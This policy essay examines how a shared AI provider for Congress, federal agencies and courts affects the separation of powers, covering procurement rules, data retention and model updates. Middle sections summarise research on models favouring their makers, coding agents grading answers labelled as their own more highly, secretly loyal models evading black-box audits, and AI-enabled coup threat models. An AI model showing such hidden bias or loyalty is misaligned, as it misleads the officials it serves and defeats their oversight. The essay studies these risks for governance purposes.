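Users notice a refusal immediately, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when Claude turned down its requests. They are less likely to notice when an answer leaves out what the rules discourage. If the product has its own filter, they may also be unable to tell whether the vendor or the model's provider is responsible.

Some rules use terms that the branches argue about. OpenAI's root rules require its models to avoid behavior that could break the law, and its published commitments rule out helping with mass surveillance. Suppose a committee is drafting a surveillance bill, an agency is planning the program and a judge is deciding whether the program is lawful. One company's view of what counts as mass surveillance could affect the answers all three get. They can use another model or do the work themselves, but only if they realize that the rule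 has affected the answer.

### Updates and retired versions

An agency might test a model in March and be using a different one in April under the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Researchers sent a tiny request every hour for more than four months to 189 model services run by ten providers. Each reply included the probabilities the model had assigned to possible outputs. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests the provider has changed the model or the software that runs it.

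The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. One of the providers, Nebius AI, told them it makes changes regularly. In 34 of the 37 cases the model was open-weight, so publishing a model's parameters doesn't stop a hosting company from altering the service. Only three of the suspected changes were in closed models, so the study is weak evidence about the companies that supply most of Congress and the courts.

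Monitoring one service in this way costs about 14 cents a year, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that works without them. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can make one output clearly more likely. Both methods can detect a change, but neither can show whether the provider made the service faster or altered how the model treats deadlines. A clerk who uses a legal research product can't easily run either test on the underlying model, so the court would have to rely on the vendor to do it.

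Even an announced update causes a problem for courts. Ho and Martin point out that a model's answer may be impossible to reproduce after an update. If a judge relied on one version's definition of "prompt" and the provider then retired that version, an appeals court could not ask it the same question.

### Different service for different customers

Providers openly treat customers differently. Anthropic left its most capable models out of the $1 offer and gave the Pentagon special ones. In a statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's rules can vary by product and by user characteristics such as age.

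Ho and Martin worry that a provider could give a customer a different model without the customer knowing. They compare AI providers with Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. An AI company could similarly recognize a court's account and provide a sanitized model. In a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, for example, the judge might try the chatbot and find it very careful. The company could also mislead a congressional committee that is deciding whether to regulate it.

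Ho and Martin don't report that any AI company has done this. They want courts to negotiate contracts that limit a vendor's ability to treat judges differently. A court could also check for itself by sending the same questions from its official account and an ordinary one. It would have to repeat each question many times, because a model's answers vary even when nobody has interfered. The comparison wouldn't work for a product sold only to courts, which would have no ordinary version.

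### Prompts, files and the secrets of three branches

A provider that runs the model for its customers receives whatever they paste in. The staffer in the water case might enter several drafts of the bill, including one with an exemption for small companies that the sponsors later dropped. A lawyer at the agency might ask which objection to the 24-hour deadline would be hardest to answer. The clerk might enter a draft opinion that the judge has not yet shown to colleagues.

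Each branch has reasons to keep such material from the other two. Legislators can compromise more easily if the executive doesn't see every position they abandon. An agency needs candid advice about the weaknesses of its own rule, and a judge needs to be able to change a draft without explaining the first version. A provider that serves all three branches and keeps their conversations could hold all of this confidential material.

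Because the accounts are separate, the risk comes from people who can reach the stored records, such as employees, hackers or investigators with a legal demand. An executive agency that wanted to know a congressional committee's plans might send its demand to the provider instead of to Congress, and the committee might hear about it too late to object. Reading stored conversations would not change the model's answers, so the staff whose work had been exposed would see no sign of it.

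Contracts can reduce this risk, depending on their terms. If a provider promises not to train on customers' text, the clerk's draft opinion should not influence later models, but the provider may still keep a copy. Ho and Martin note that when a judge switches off training in a personal account, the company may still retain conversations so that its staff can review them for abuse or to personalize the account. It can also change its terms later. They want courts to insist on zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of the text. The court would then need to keep its own copy, or nobody could later establish what the model had told the clerk.

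In June 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for federal AI contracts. According to PubK, a publisher of contracting news, the clause would bar companies from training models on government data or using the data commercially, restrict access, and require notice of security incidents within 72 hours. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, add that these duties would extend to developers with no direct government contract. This could matter for a tool like CoCounsel, whose customers deal with Thomson Reuters, not Anthropic. But PubK mentions an exception for embedded commercial products, which might cover some of these tools.

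The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when contractors commented on it in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Even if GSA adopts it, Congress and the courts would probably have to add similar terms themselves, because they buy through their own contracts.

Customers generally can't verify from outside that a provider has deleted their text, so they have to trust the provider or pay for an audit. The Pentagon avoids much of this problem by running Claude on its own or its contractors' systems, where Anthropic can't see what users enter.

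### A company with business before every branch

An AI provider probably has no stake in how a water dispute ends, but it would have one in a bill requiring AI companies to report security failures. A staffer might draft that bill with a model from one of the companies it would regulate. The agency might use the same model to write the reporting rules while negotiating its next contract with the company. If the company challenged the rules in court, the clerk might ask the same model to summarize the company's brief.

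Much of this conflict of interest already exists. Congress can regulate AI companies, agencies buy from them, and Anthropic has sued some of its government customers. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company in litigation should not be able to revise its strategy using the judge's prompt history. Only that company would have the history, and the opposing party would not know it had been used. Ho and Martin don't accuse any company of doing this.

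There is better evidence that some models are less critical of the companies that made them. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss the stories, using 25 kinds of prompt. Other models scored how favorable each answer was. The analysis adjusted for how damaging each story was and how favorable each model was toward all the companies, then measured any additional favorability toward the model's own maker.

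On the resulting scale, 1 means that a company's models are as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else, and 0 means no difference. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Anthropic's score corresponds to only about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale used to grade the answers.

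One example in the study, close to legislative work, used a story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. When asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's newest model answered no and pointed to lawsuits against OpenAI. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favorable to DeepSeek, so it isn't typical. It is also defensible, and a staffer who read it alone could not have identified it as bias.

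The cause is unknown. A company might train the bias into a model deliberately, or produce it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias on its own. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least bias, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognizing when they are being tested.

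In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in questions that weren't about scandals. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

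Another of their tests resembles an agency comparing bids from AI companies. They asked coding agents to grade a file of answers, all written by the same model but labeled as coming from different models. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse in one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the effects were small and that they developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors.

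Small effects still matter if they point in the same direction, because staff in every branch may be asking the same model about its maker. The simplest protection is to use another company's model, or none, for work that affects the provider. Finke and Casper also suggest training models to disclose the conflict of interest. Disclosure would warn a clerk who asks the model to summarize a brief, but the clerk would still have to read the brief to find out whether the model's summary was fair.

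### Secret loyalties

In the extreme case, someone could deliberately build a model with a secret loyalty, which would appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing somebody else's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this threat in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

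They are mainly concerned with coups, especially ones that use military AI far more capable than the models of 2025. A secretly loyal model in a civilian government could have much less visible effects. It might weaken a clause in a bill, suggest a convenient exception to a regulation and leave an argument out of a court summary. Staff in each branch could take the change in their own work for an ordinary mistake.

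Secrecy separates this threat from a bias that a provider announces. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with a loyalty written into a model's published rules, but can't deal with one that nobody outside knows about. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of that paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The bias that Finke and Casper measured would therefore count as a secret loyalty only if someone had planned and concealed it.

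The summary's closest example to a secret loyalty in a deployed product is Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended, and if so, it was not a secret loyalty under this definition. Nobody has shown that an AI system deployed in a government has a secret loyalty.

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take so much technical work. They expected this to become easier as AI took over model development, since fewer people would be in a position to notice. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models still lacked the abilities to scheme for someone across many different situations, but might soon acquire them.

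Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testing alone did not reliably detect secret loyalties in small test models, and that checking the training data worked better. A government that only questions a finished model before buying it could therefore miss a secret loyalty.

Some proposed safeguards apply before and during training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers filter their training data for suspicious material and keep records of what data they used and where it came from, which auditors can inspect. Forethought recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review the code. It also recommends security measures that bind even the most senior executives, because they pose the greatest threat.

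Another safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's parameters immediately after training. If the developer stores the code in several safe places, people can later compare it with one computed from the model in use. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the parameters, but the check would not detect a loyalty the model already had when training ended.

Independent auditors would therefore need to examine the model's parameters and training data, and ideally the training code and development logs too. The summary of the secret loyalties paper also recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Banerjee and Aarne think all the defenses they reviewed are significantly underdeveloped, and they doubt that market incentives alone will fix this.

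Agencies are poorly placed to do such an audit themselves, because Vought's memo tells them to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's parameters. An outside auditor with its own agreement with the provider could still do the audit. If the executive alone chose that auditor and received the findings, Congress and the courts would depend on the executive to tell them whether their own model was safe to use.

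## Does a common provider undo the separation of persons?

The staffer, the official and the clerk in the water example hold one post each, so the water company could not challenge the regulation by arguing that one person had held two posts. But a constitution can have rules that everyone obeys but that restrain nobody. Vile distinguished such nominal constitutions from effective ones. He also rejected the opposite view, that institutions are "window-dressing" for the real forces of politics, because politicians normally have to act within those institutions.

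### The argument that it does

1. The rule against serving in two branches exists so that no single will directs all three.
2. Officials who adopt a model's work let the model direct part of their own.
3. One provider shapes how that model answers, whichever branch is asking.
4. If officials in all three branches adopt the same model's work, they may therefore act under one company's influence, although nobody holds two posts.

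The premise about a single will restates Vile's reason for the rule, which was to stop one group from controlling the whole machinery of the state. Madison's definition of tyranny, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Obscurity Which Reigns*, is just as broad. It covers all powers "in the same hands", whether those hands are "hereditary, self-appointed, or elective", although Madison had rulers in mind.

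Some officials take much more direction from AI models than others do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. He doesn't assume chatbots are completely right, but says "they put you on the right path". Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, who was working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Flood's staff could check that answer, but it is harder to check whether a chatbot has put someone on the right path.

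O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, considers a much larger handover, in which a few AI systems do nearly all the work of entire departments. He argues that the design of those systems would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, so he wants Congress to approve the most sensitive ones individually, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If choosing a model resembles making an appointment, a rule about who may hold which appointments seems relevant to that choice.

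Some evidence also suggests that choosing a provider means choosing a way of reading policy. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* reports that ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as some competitors to recognize that a policy had several goals. It warns that an update could change how a vendor's model reads the same text.

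The argument's weak point is the word "will", because nobody at the provider wanted "prompt" to mean 24 hours. If three officials had relied on the same faulty textbook, we would say that they shared a mistake, not that the publisher had governed them. A shared mistake weakens checks and balances, because the branches stop noticing each other's errors, but the separation of persons is about who is in charge. A provider would breach that separation if it deliberately steered the branches, but there is no known case of this. Without one, showing a breach requires a reason to think that the ability to steer them is enough.

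### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives such a reason. He defends a republican idea of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. On this view, people are free when they are not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one.

Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* develops the idea by comparing it with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes a choice unfree only if it stops people from doing what they prefer. Isaiah Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person doesn't want to take.

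Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors but leaves them all open. Nobody is interfering, so the choice passes Berlin's test. Pettit thinks the choice is still unfree, because the person can choose only as long as the doorkeeper allows it. He calls this standby control, and accepts that a corporate body can have it as well as an individual.

An AI provider can restrict its customers' options in several ways. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that firms in the AI supply chain can ration scarce capacity, set licensing terms, change interfaces or decline to serve a customer. Pettit also counts misleading people about their options as a way of hindering them. If the model wrongly told the official that the statute ruled out a 72-hour deadline, the official would still have the legal power to choose 72 hours but would have no reason to consider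 it. An agency would notice a refusal of service much sooner than such a false statement.

Pettit's theory concerns the freedom of people, so it applies to the branches of government through the citizens they govern. In *A republican dispersion of powers* (2020), Pettit argues that a state can avoid dominating its citizens only if it divides its power among bodies that constrain one another. A household that wants safe water relies on the legislature, the agency and the court to constrain one another. If all three rely on one company not to interfere, the household's protection depends on the company's goodwill. On Pettit's view, that dependence would be objectionable even if the company always behaved well.

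This version of the argument is easy to overuse because it needs no evidence that a provider has steered anything. It could be stretched to cover an electricity company that could black out all three branches, or a general who could stage a coup. But Pettit objects to power that someone can use at their own discretion, and regulators and contracts leave the electricity company little discretion. He also argues that an offer people can refuse gives them another option, while one they can't refuse reduces their freedom, even if they welcome it. By that reasoning, a model's draft doesn't harm a clerk's independence if the clerk can throw it away, but the provider's power grows as throwing it away becomes harder.

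Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power by the size of its effect on each person, the range of choices it covers and the number of people subject to it. A model's effect on a single decision is usually small. But government staff use general-purpose models for almost anything, including bills on water and surveillance, and a common provider reaches all three branches. Lazar notes that in an evenly divided electorate, moving each voter by a fraction of a percent could have a large total effect. Similarly, a model's slight tilt toward fixed deadlines might matter little in one statute but have a large combined effect across several hundred.

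Some people might welcome a model that leads every branch to read the word "prompt" the same way, since citizens benefit from consistent law. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin argued that law will contradict itself unless it has a single commander. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, replies that separate bodies can produce coherent law if they work under common rules. He compares them to the colleges of Oxford, which together make up a university although none of them runs it.

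### No office, and officials still decide

The simplest objection is that the provider holds no office in any branch. The Heritage Foundation describes an actual breach of the rule. Senator Lindsey Graham, who was also an officer in the Air Force Reserves, sat on a military appeals panel that reviewed an airman's conviction. A higher military court held that a sitting member of Congress could not serve as a judge on that panel and invalidated the proceedings. If Graham had not taken part and the panel had used the same AI model as the Senate, the airman would have had no such claim.

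This is correct as a statement of US law, but the English rule from which the American one descends covered more than officeholders. A statute of 1700 excluded from the House of Commons anyone who held a paid office under the king and anyone who "receives a pension from the Crown". A pensioner has no official duties, so Parliament was evidently worried about members depending on the Crown as well as about people holding two posts.

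The comparison with pensions is imperfect, however. A member who voted against the king might lose an income, while a staffer loses nothing by rejecting a model's draft. The provider influences what officials know rather than what they want. An official who distrusts the draft can therefore easily resist it, but one who trusts it may not notice its influence.

Goodwin and Salem cite research showing that people tend to trust AI recommendations over human judgment even when they know the AI may be wrong. This matters for the claim that officials still decide. Goodwin and Salem worry that officials will hand over decisions in small steps, none of which seems worth opposing.

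Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems have become centers of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. By their test, a system qualifies if others have to arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. It does not have to be conscious. One of their examples is a British welfare system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest this because the staff they dealt with also relied on the system.

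The clerk's model does not pass this test, since the clerk can bypass it by opening the filings. The article is also difficult to use here because it attributes power to the AI system, while the separation of persons is about whoever directs the branches. Lazar answers that power belongs to the people who design or deploy a system as long as they effectively control it. If the system's behavior comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale they cannot control, the system itself may exercise power. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude already do so over their users. Where the system itself exercises power, the company may be unable to direct the branches even if it wants to, although its model still affects all of them.

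### How a provider differs from other shared suppliers

The three branches have long shared dictionaries, legal databases and office software. A few law schools train many of the people who run all three branches, and lobbyists draft bills. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) treat AI as another of these outside influences. They note that judges have always consulted dictionaries and expert witnesses, and suggest that a legislator with a trustworthy AI tool under "his exclusive control" may be preferable to one who depends on lobbyists.

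Some sharing is deliberate. Pettit lists outsourcing to independent agencies, such as a bureau of statistics, among the ways to disperse power. A ministry, a parliament and a court can argue more productively when they all use the same unemployment figure.

But a bureau of statistics has a narrow job and is generally run by people the state appoints, whereas an AI provider answers questions on every subject and appoints its own management. Goodwin and Salem draw a similar contrast with other contractors. A tank or an ordinary program needs a person to decide how to use it, and even the private security company Blackwater worked within fairly definite limits in Iraq. Agencies buy AI to supply "intelligence" in general, so they could always ask it to decide more.

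The difference between a model and a legal database is smaller. When the clerk searches Westlaw for cases on "prompt", it returns judgments that judges wrote and the clerk can read, whereas a model writes the answer itself. But a database also ranks its results, which affects the cases that lawyers notice, and products like CoCounsel now combine a database with a model.

Law schools probably influence officials more deeply than any model does today, but professors disagree with one another, and their graduates spend decades learning from other people. A provider can change its model for every customer with one update, whereas no dean can change in a weekend how thousands of former students read a word. Lobbyists usually work for a known client. A legislator who receives a draft from the water industry knows whose interests to look for, and the tenants' group can offer a rival draft.

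Schneier and Sanders do not think the comparison with older tools settles the matter. They accept that independent judges may choose AI models for themselves, but they worry about large technology companies building and operating one dominant product for the whole judiciary. Their principle that AI in a democracy should spread power out applies at least as strongly to a product that dominates three branches.

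One provider can become dominant without anyone planning it. The House issued its first 40 ChatGPT licenses in 2023, according to The Next Web, and by the time it imposed restrictions the following year, staff already treated "ChatGPT" as a synonym for AI. Courts could also come to rely on one provider without noticing. As Schneier and Sanders point out, a judge acting alone can consult a model and may have no duty to disclose it.

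### Constitutions that let the same people serve twice

Ministers in Britain and Australia sit in parliament, and the United States has let judges hold executive posts. Given these overlaps, it seems odd to object to the branches merely sharing a supplier.

Pettit prefers the parliamentary system, for reasons that help to answer this objection. He compares lawmaking to publishing. In Australia the governing party is in effect the sole author, because it controls both the executive and the legislature. Its editors are mostly outsiders, including the courts, independent authorities, campaign groups and the press, who can reject the author's text or push for changes. In the United States any member of Congress can try to be an author, and other members edit the text beyond recognition before an outside editor sees it.

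On this account, the overlap between ministers and legislators is tolerable because other bodies can still edit what they produce. If only ministers and their party colleagues shared a model, little would change, since they already act together. It would matter more if the courts, the opposition and campaign groups also used it, because the author and the editors would then be open to the same influence. In Britain, Microsoft's Copilot is available to both civil servants and judges, who are among the editors.

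Overlap between ministers and legislators is also public. Voters know that the prime minister sits in parliament, and they can remove the governing party at an election. They have no such power over an AI company, and may not know which one their court uses.

### One model with opposing instructions

A water company's lawyer can ask a model to attack a regulation while the government's lawyer asks the same model to defend it. The model will do both, much as two English barristers from the same chambers can appear against each other, so it is hard to see a single will behind the two arguments.

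But the three officials in the water example didn't give opposing instructions. The staffer wanted gaps found, the official wanted a definition and the clerk wanted a summary. Each asked for neutral help and left the model to decide what neutral meant, and a tendency from training can have the most influence on that kind of decision. Opposing instructions are also subject to the provider's own rules, which rank above anything a user asks for.

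Waldron thought the Diplock judges' discipline was too weak to substitute for having different people in each role, and a model used by three branches in separate conversations still has the same training in all of them. The clerk can reduce the problem by asking the model for the best case on each side. Judges get much of this benefit anyway from hearing opposing lawyers, but a committee staffer checking an uncontroversial bill usually doesn't get it.

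### Weaker branches with better tools

Keeping AI out of Congress and the courts would avoid a common provider, but it might leave both worse off. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) recommends more use of AI in the legislature and judiciary, because they will need it to oversee an executive that uses it heavily. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts and Congress could get cheap expertise on whether an agency's decision was right by questioning an AI system about it. They now often check only whether the agency followed the proper procedure.

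A congressional committee could find many more faults in agency rules by using a model, even one it shares with the agency. As a rough illustration, suppose the committee has time to examine one rule in twenty and finds 90% of the faults in those it examines, or 4.5% of all faults. With a model, it could screen every rule. Even if the model shared so many blind spots with the agency's model that it found only half of the faults, the committee would find about eleven times as many as before.

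The benefit disappears for anything the provider wants to hide, because a model trained to overlook a fault would overlook it for the committee too. Equal access also doesn't require a single provider. Forethought itself wants any government-led AI project to guarantee that no single company ends up controlling all the technology. The objection is therefore a good argument for giving Congress and the courts capable models, but a weaker one for giving them the same model the executive uses.

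In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published by the legal research group LawAI, Rozenshtein (2025) sees the larger danger in the presidency. He expects AI to expand presidential power through permanent emergencies, automated enforcement of every law, government propaganda and secret military systems. It could also give presidents real control over nearly three million employees, which they have never had. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". A model trained on a president's speeches and posts could check every government memo against the president's views.

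As evidence that this has begun, Rozenshtein cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which used Meta's Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. He notes that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can run Llama. On this view, a provider that can refuse is a safeguard, and removing its power might only strengthen the president.

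A company is an unreliable safeguard, though. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid providers to retain any data, so a company may not know what its model is doing. Goodwin and Salem object that the limits end up in procurement contracts, and political appointees can dominate the negotiations. These negotiations lack many of the protections that apply when an agency writes a regulation, when it normally has to notify the public and consider comments, and career civil servants do much of the work. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to set the limits by statute, as it did when the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 restricted federal purchases from certain Chinese companies.

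The two dangers can also combine. A president who can pressure a provider could influence the work of Congress and the courts through it. This would be closer to what the framers of the Incompatibility Clause feared than a company pursuing its own ends, because the single will acting across the branches would be the president's.

### What the answer depends on

These arguments depend largely on the facts of each case, including how much judgment officials hand over, whether the provider could steer the model's answers without anyone noticing, and whether a branch could stop using the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount how the British government dropped an algorithm that had assigned school exam grades in 2020 and went back to teachers' assessments. This was possible because the teachers still knew their pupils. An office that has reorganized its work around a model, and no longer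 employs people who can do the work without it, has no such alternative.

Finally, outsiders need to be able to check what the provider does. Journalists can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Tech Policy Press's *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* notes that the act does not cover private companies. Outsiders can examine a bill, a regulation or a judgment, but they have no similar right to see how the provider trained the model that helped write it.

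A clerk who summarizes filings with a model relies on it in part to select what deserves attention. The provider could in principle slant the summary, and the clerk might not notice. But the parties know what is in the filings they wrote, and if the court's ruling ignores a party's main point, its lawyers can raise that on appeal. The clerk can also go back to reading the filings, though this would take longer. The use of a model here creates a risk of error but does not breach the separation of persons, even if a legislative staffer and an agency official use the same model. A case in which the provider is a party would be different, because the company would have a motive to steer the result. Federal judges' documented use of AI mostly resembles this clerk's, and few of them draft opinions with it.

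Suppose all three branches adopt the model's drafts nearly unread. The committee forwards a bill that the model wrote, the agency publishes the model's regulation, and the judge signs the model's opinion. A water company that asked why "prompt" means 24 hours would get three official documents, but nobody in any branch could say who had chosen the number. The provider could shape all three documents, because the people best placed to notice would no longer be reading them closely. To stop using the provider, each branch would have to rebuild a staff that could draft and judge without the model.

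In this case, the argument for a breach succeeds. The officials' only part in deciding is to sign, and better tools have not strengthened Congress or the courts, because neither uses them to check anything. On Pettit's view, the conclusion would hold even if the provider never altered a word. It would change only if the provider had lost its power over the model, for instance because the branches ran a fixed copy that outsiders had thoroughly examined. There would then be no doorkeeper and no single will. Waldron's demand for separate stages of lawmaking, administration and judgment would still go unmet, because no person would do the work at any stage.

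## Buying from several providers

A government can reduce its dependence on one AI company by buying from others too. People use "diversity" for two such arrangements, which protect the branches from different risks. With separate providers, each branch relies on a different company. For example, Congress might use Anthropic's models, the agencies OpenAI's and the courts Google's. With pooled providers, every branch can use all three and switch among them.

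### Outages, slants and leaks

Suppose each of the three companies is unavailable 5% of the time, and a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Five percent is about 18 days a year, close to the 19 days for which the June 2026 directive took Anthropic's newest models offline. The chance that all three companies are down at once is

0.05³ = 0.0125%

or about an hour a year. The chance that at least one is down is

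1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

or about 52 days a year.

| | One provider for all | Separate providers | Pooled providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given branch has no service | 5% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| At least one branch has no service | 5% | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| All three branches have no service | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |
| Companies that reach every branch | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If each branch buys from a different provider, each branch's service is as unreliable as before. Congressional staff still lose their model for about 18 days a year, but usually while the agencies and courts still have theirs. This helps anyone who needs some part of the government to keep working. It could be worse for checks and balances than a common outage, because a committee reading a budget request by hand would face an agency that still had its model. Sharing a pool of providers almost eliminates outages, provided staff can switch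 between them at once.

The arithmetic also holds only if failures are accidental. A president who wanted to hamper Congress could do so more easily with separate providers, because an order like the June directive could take away Congress's model without affecting the agencies' model. With a common provider, the same order would also hurt the executive branch. With pooled providers, it would have to cover three companies, any of which might sue.

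If each branch buys from a different provider, a company that slants its model can reach only one branch, and another branch's model may expose the slant. When all the branches share the same three providers, each company can reach every branch, but staff can avoid a company that has a stake in their work. For example, if Google is a party to a case, a court that has only Google's model must use it or work without AI, while a court with all three models can use a competitor's, though that may have a bias of its own.

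Pooling is the worst arrangement for keeping conversations secret. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its customers' conversations. With one provider, the yearly chance that a break-in exposes all three branches is 1%. With pooled providers it is about 3%, because a break-in at any of the three companies could expose all three branches, although only the conversations stored at that company. With separate providers, there is also about a 3% chance that at least one branch is exposed, but all three would be exposed in the same year only about once in a million years.

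### Who could impose either arrangement

Any branch can use several providers on its own, and both chambers of Congress have partly done so, with the House approving four chatbots and the Senate three. Giving each branch a different provider would require the branches to agree on who gets which company, because no office buys software for all three. If two branches wanted the same company, one would have to give way. Congress could try to settle the matter by statute, but legislators would then be choosing the judges' supplier, which comes close to the kind of dependence Madison wanted to avoid.

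Even a single chamber would struggle to keep such an agreement. The Senate's procurement regulations, printed in the Congressional Record in May 2026, put the Rules Committee in charge of central purchases but exempt senators' personal offices, committee purchases of up to $100,000 and subscriptions to research databases. If the committee banned the agencies' provider from central contracts, the ban would miss many important purchases, perhaps including a legal research service with a built-in model. The ban would also conflict with the Senate's general policy of giving every qualified company a fair chance to compete.

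The same regulations give the executive some influence over the Senate's choices. The Senate may not knowingly award a contract worth more than $10,000 to a company that federal records list as ineligible. Executive agencies decide most of these exclusions. An agency that debarred an AI company could therefore keep it out of the Senate's central contracts unless the Rules Committee's chair granted a waiver. No AI provider is known to have been kept out this way.

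### Federal rules on vendor lock-in

A customer suffers from vendor lock-in when it would like to change supplier but finds the change too costly. The main federal rules on lock-in for AI come from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Agencies must write protections into their contracts, such as:

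- a duty on the vendor to pass on the knowledge that a successor would need
- data and models in a form that the agency can move elsewhere
- rights to any code or model that the vendor produces under the contract
- clear licensing and pricing

Agencies must be able to test the system regularly, using data the vendor can't see. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version if a new one falls below the agreed standard.

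In the water example, these terms would let the official take saved instructions, drafts and test questions to another company, but not the model. Claude or ChatGPT existed before the contract, so an agency that leaves the provider loses access to it.

The rules let an agency buy everything from one company, as long as it could leave at a reasonable cost. They don't address the possibility that Congress or a court depends on the same company. They bind only executive agencies, and they exclude the intelligence agencies, national security systems and ordinary commercial products with some AI inside. For example, they don't cover a word processor that suggests spellings, but they probably cover one that an agency uses mainly for its AI. The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from late September 2025, and to older contracts renewed from then on.

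GSA was still citing the memo as current policy a year and a half after it appeared. Vought's later memo on ideological neutrality added different contract terms, which agencies had to include in their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.

In late September 2026, GSA issued the final version of its own standard data clause, which contractors had criticized over the summer. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It gives a contractor seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain a language model, some of which Vought's rules might not cover.

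It does less for an agency that wants to leave its provider. If the government ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, and the agency would have to pay the rest. A June draft, summarized by the law firm Alston & Bird, included a data portability term to limit lock-in and required contractors to give thirty days' notice before replacing a model. A court could use that time to save the old model's answers before the vendor withdrew it.

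### One buyer for every provider

GSA wants to be the "one buyer" of technology for federal agencies, as FedScoop put it. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, defended this policy at a webinar in August. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she argued that agencies that buy separately duplicate one another's work, get different terms and lose bargaining power.

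OpenAI's original $1 agreement covered only executive agencies. In October 2026, GSA replaced it with one that is also open to the legislative and judicial branches. Congress and the courts would probably get a worse price if they bargained alone. The agreement also saves the Senate effort, because Senate regulations treat an order from GSA's catalogue as the result of full and open competition.

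If all three branches buy through one executive agency, they share a buyer even when they use different providers. OpenAI's agreement incorporates the AI terms of the General Services Administration (GSA). Under GSA's new AI clause, the government may suspend use of a model at any time and may test it for "unsolicited ideological content". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A legislature or court that bought on these terms would need to ensure that only it could exercise these rights over its own orders.

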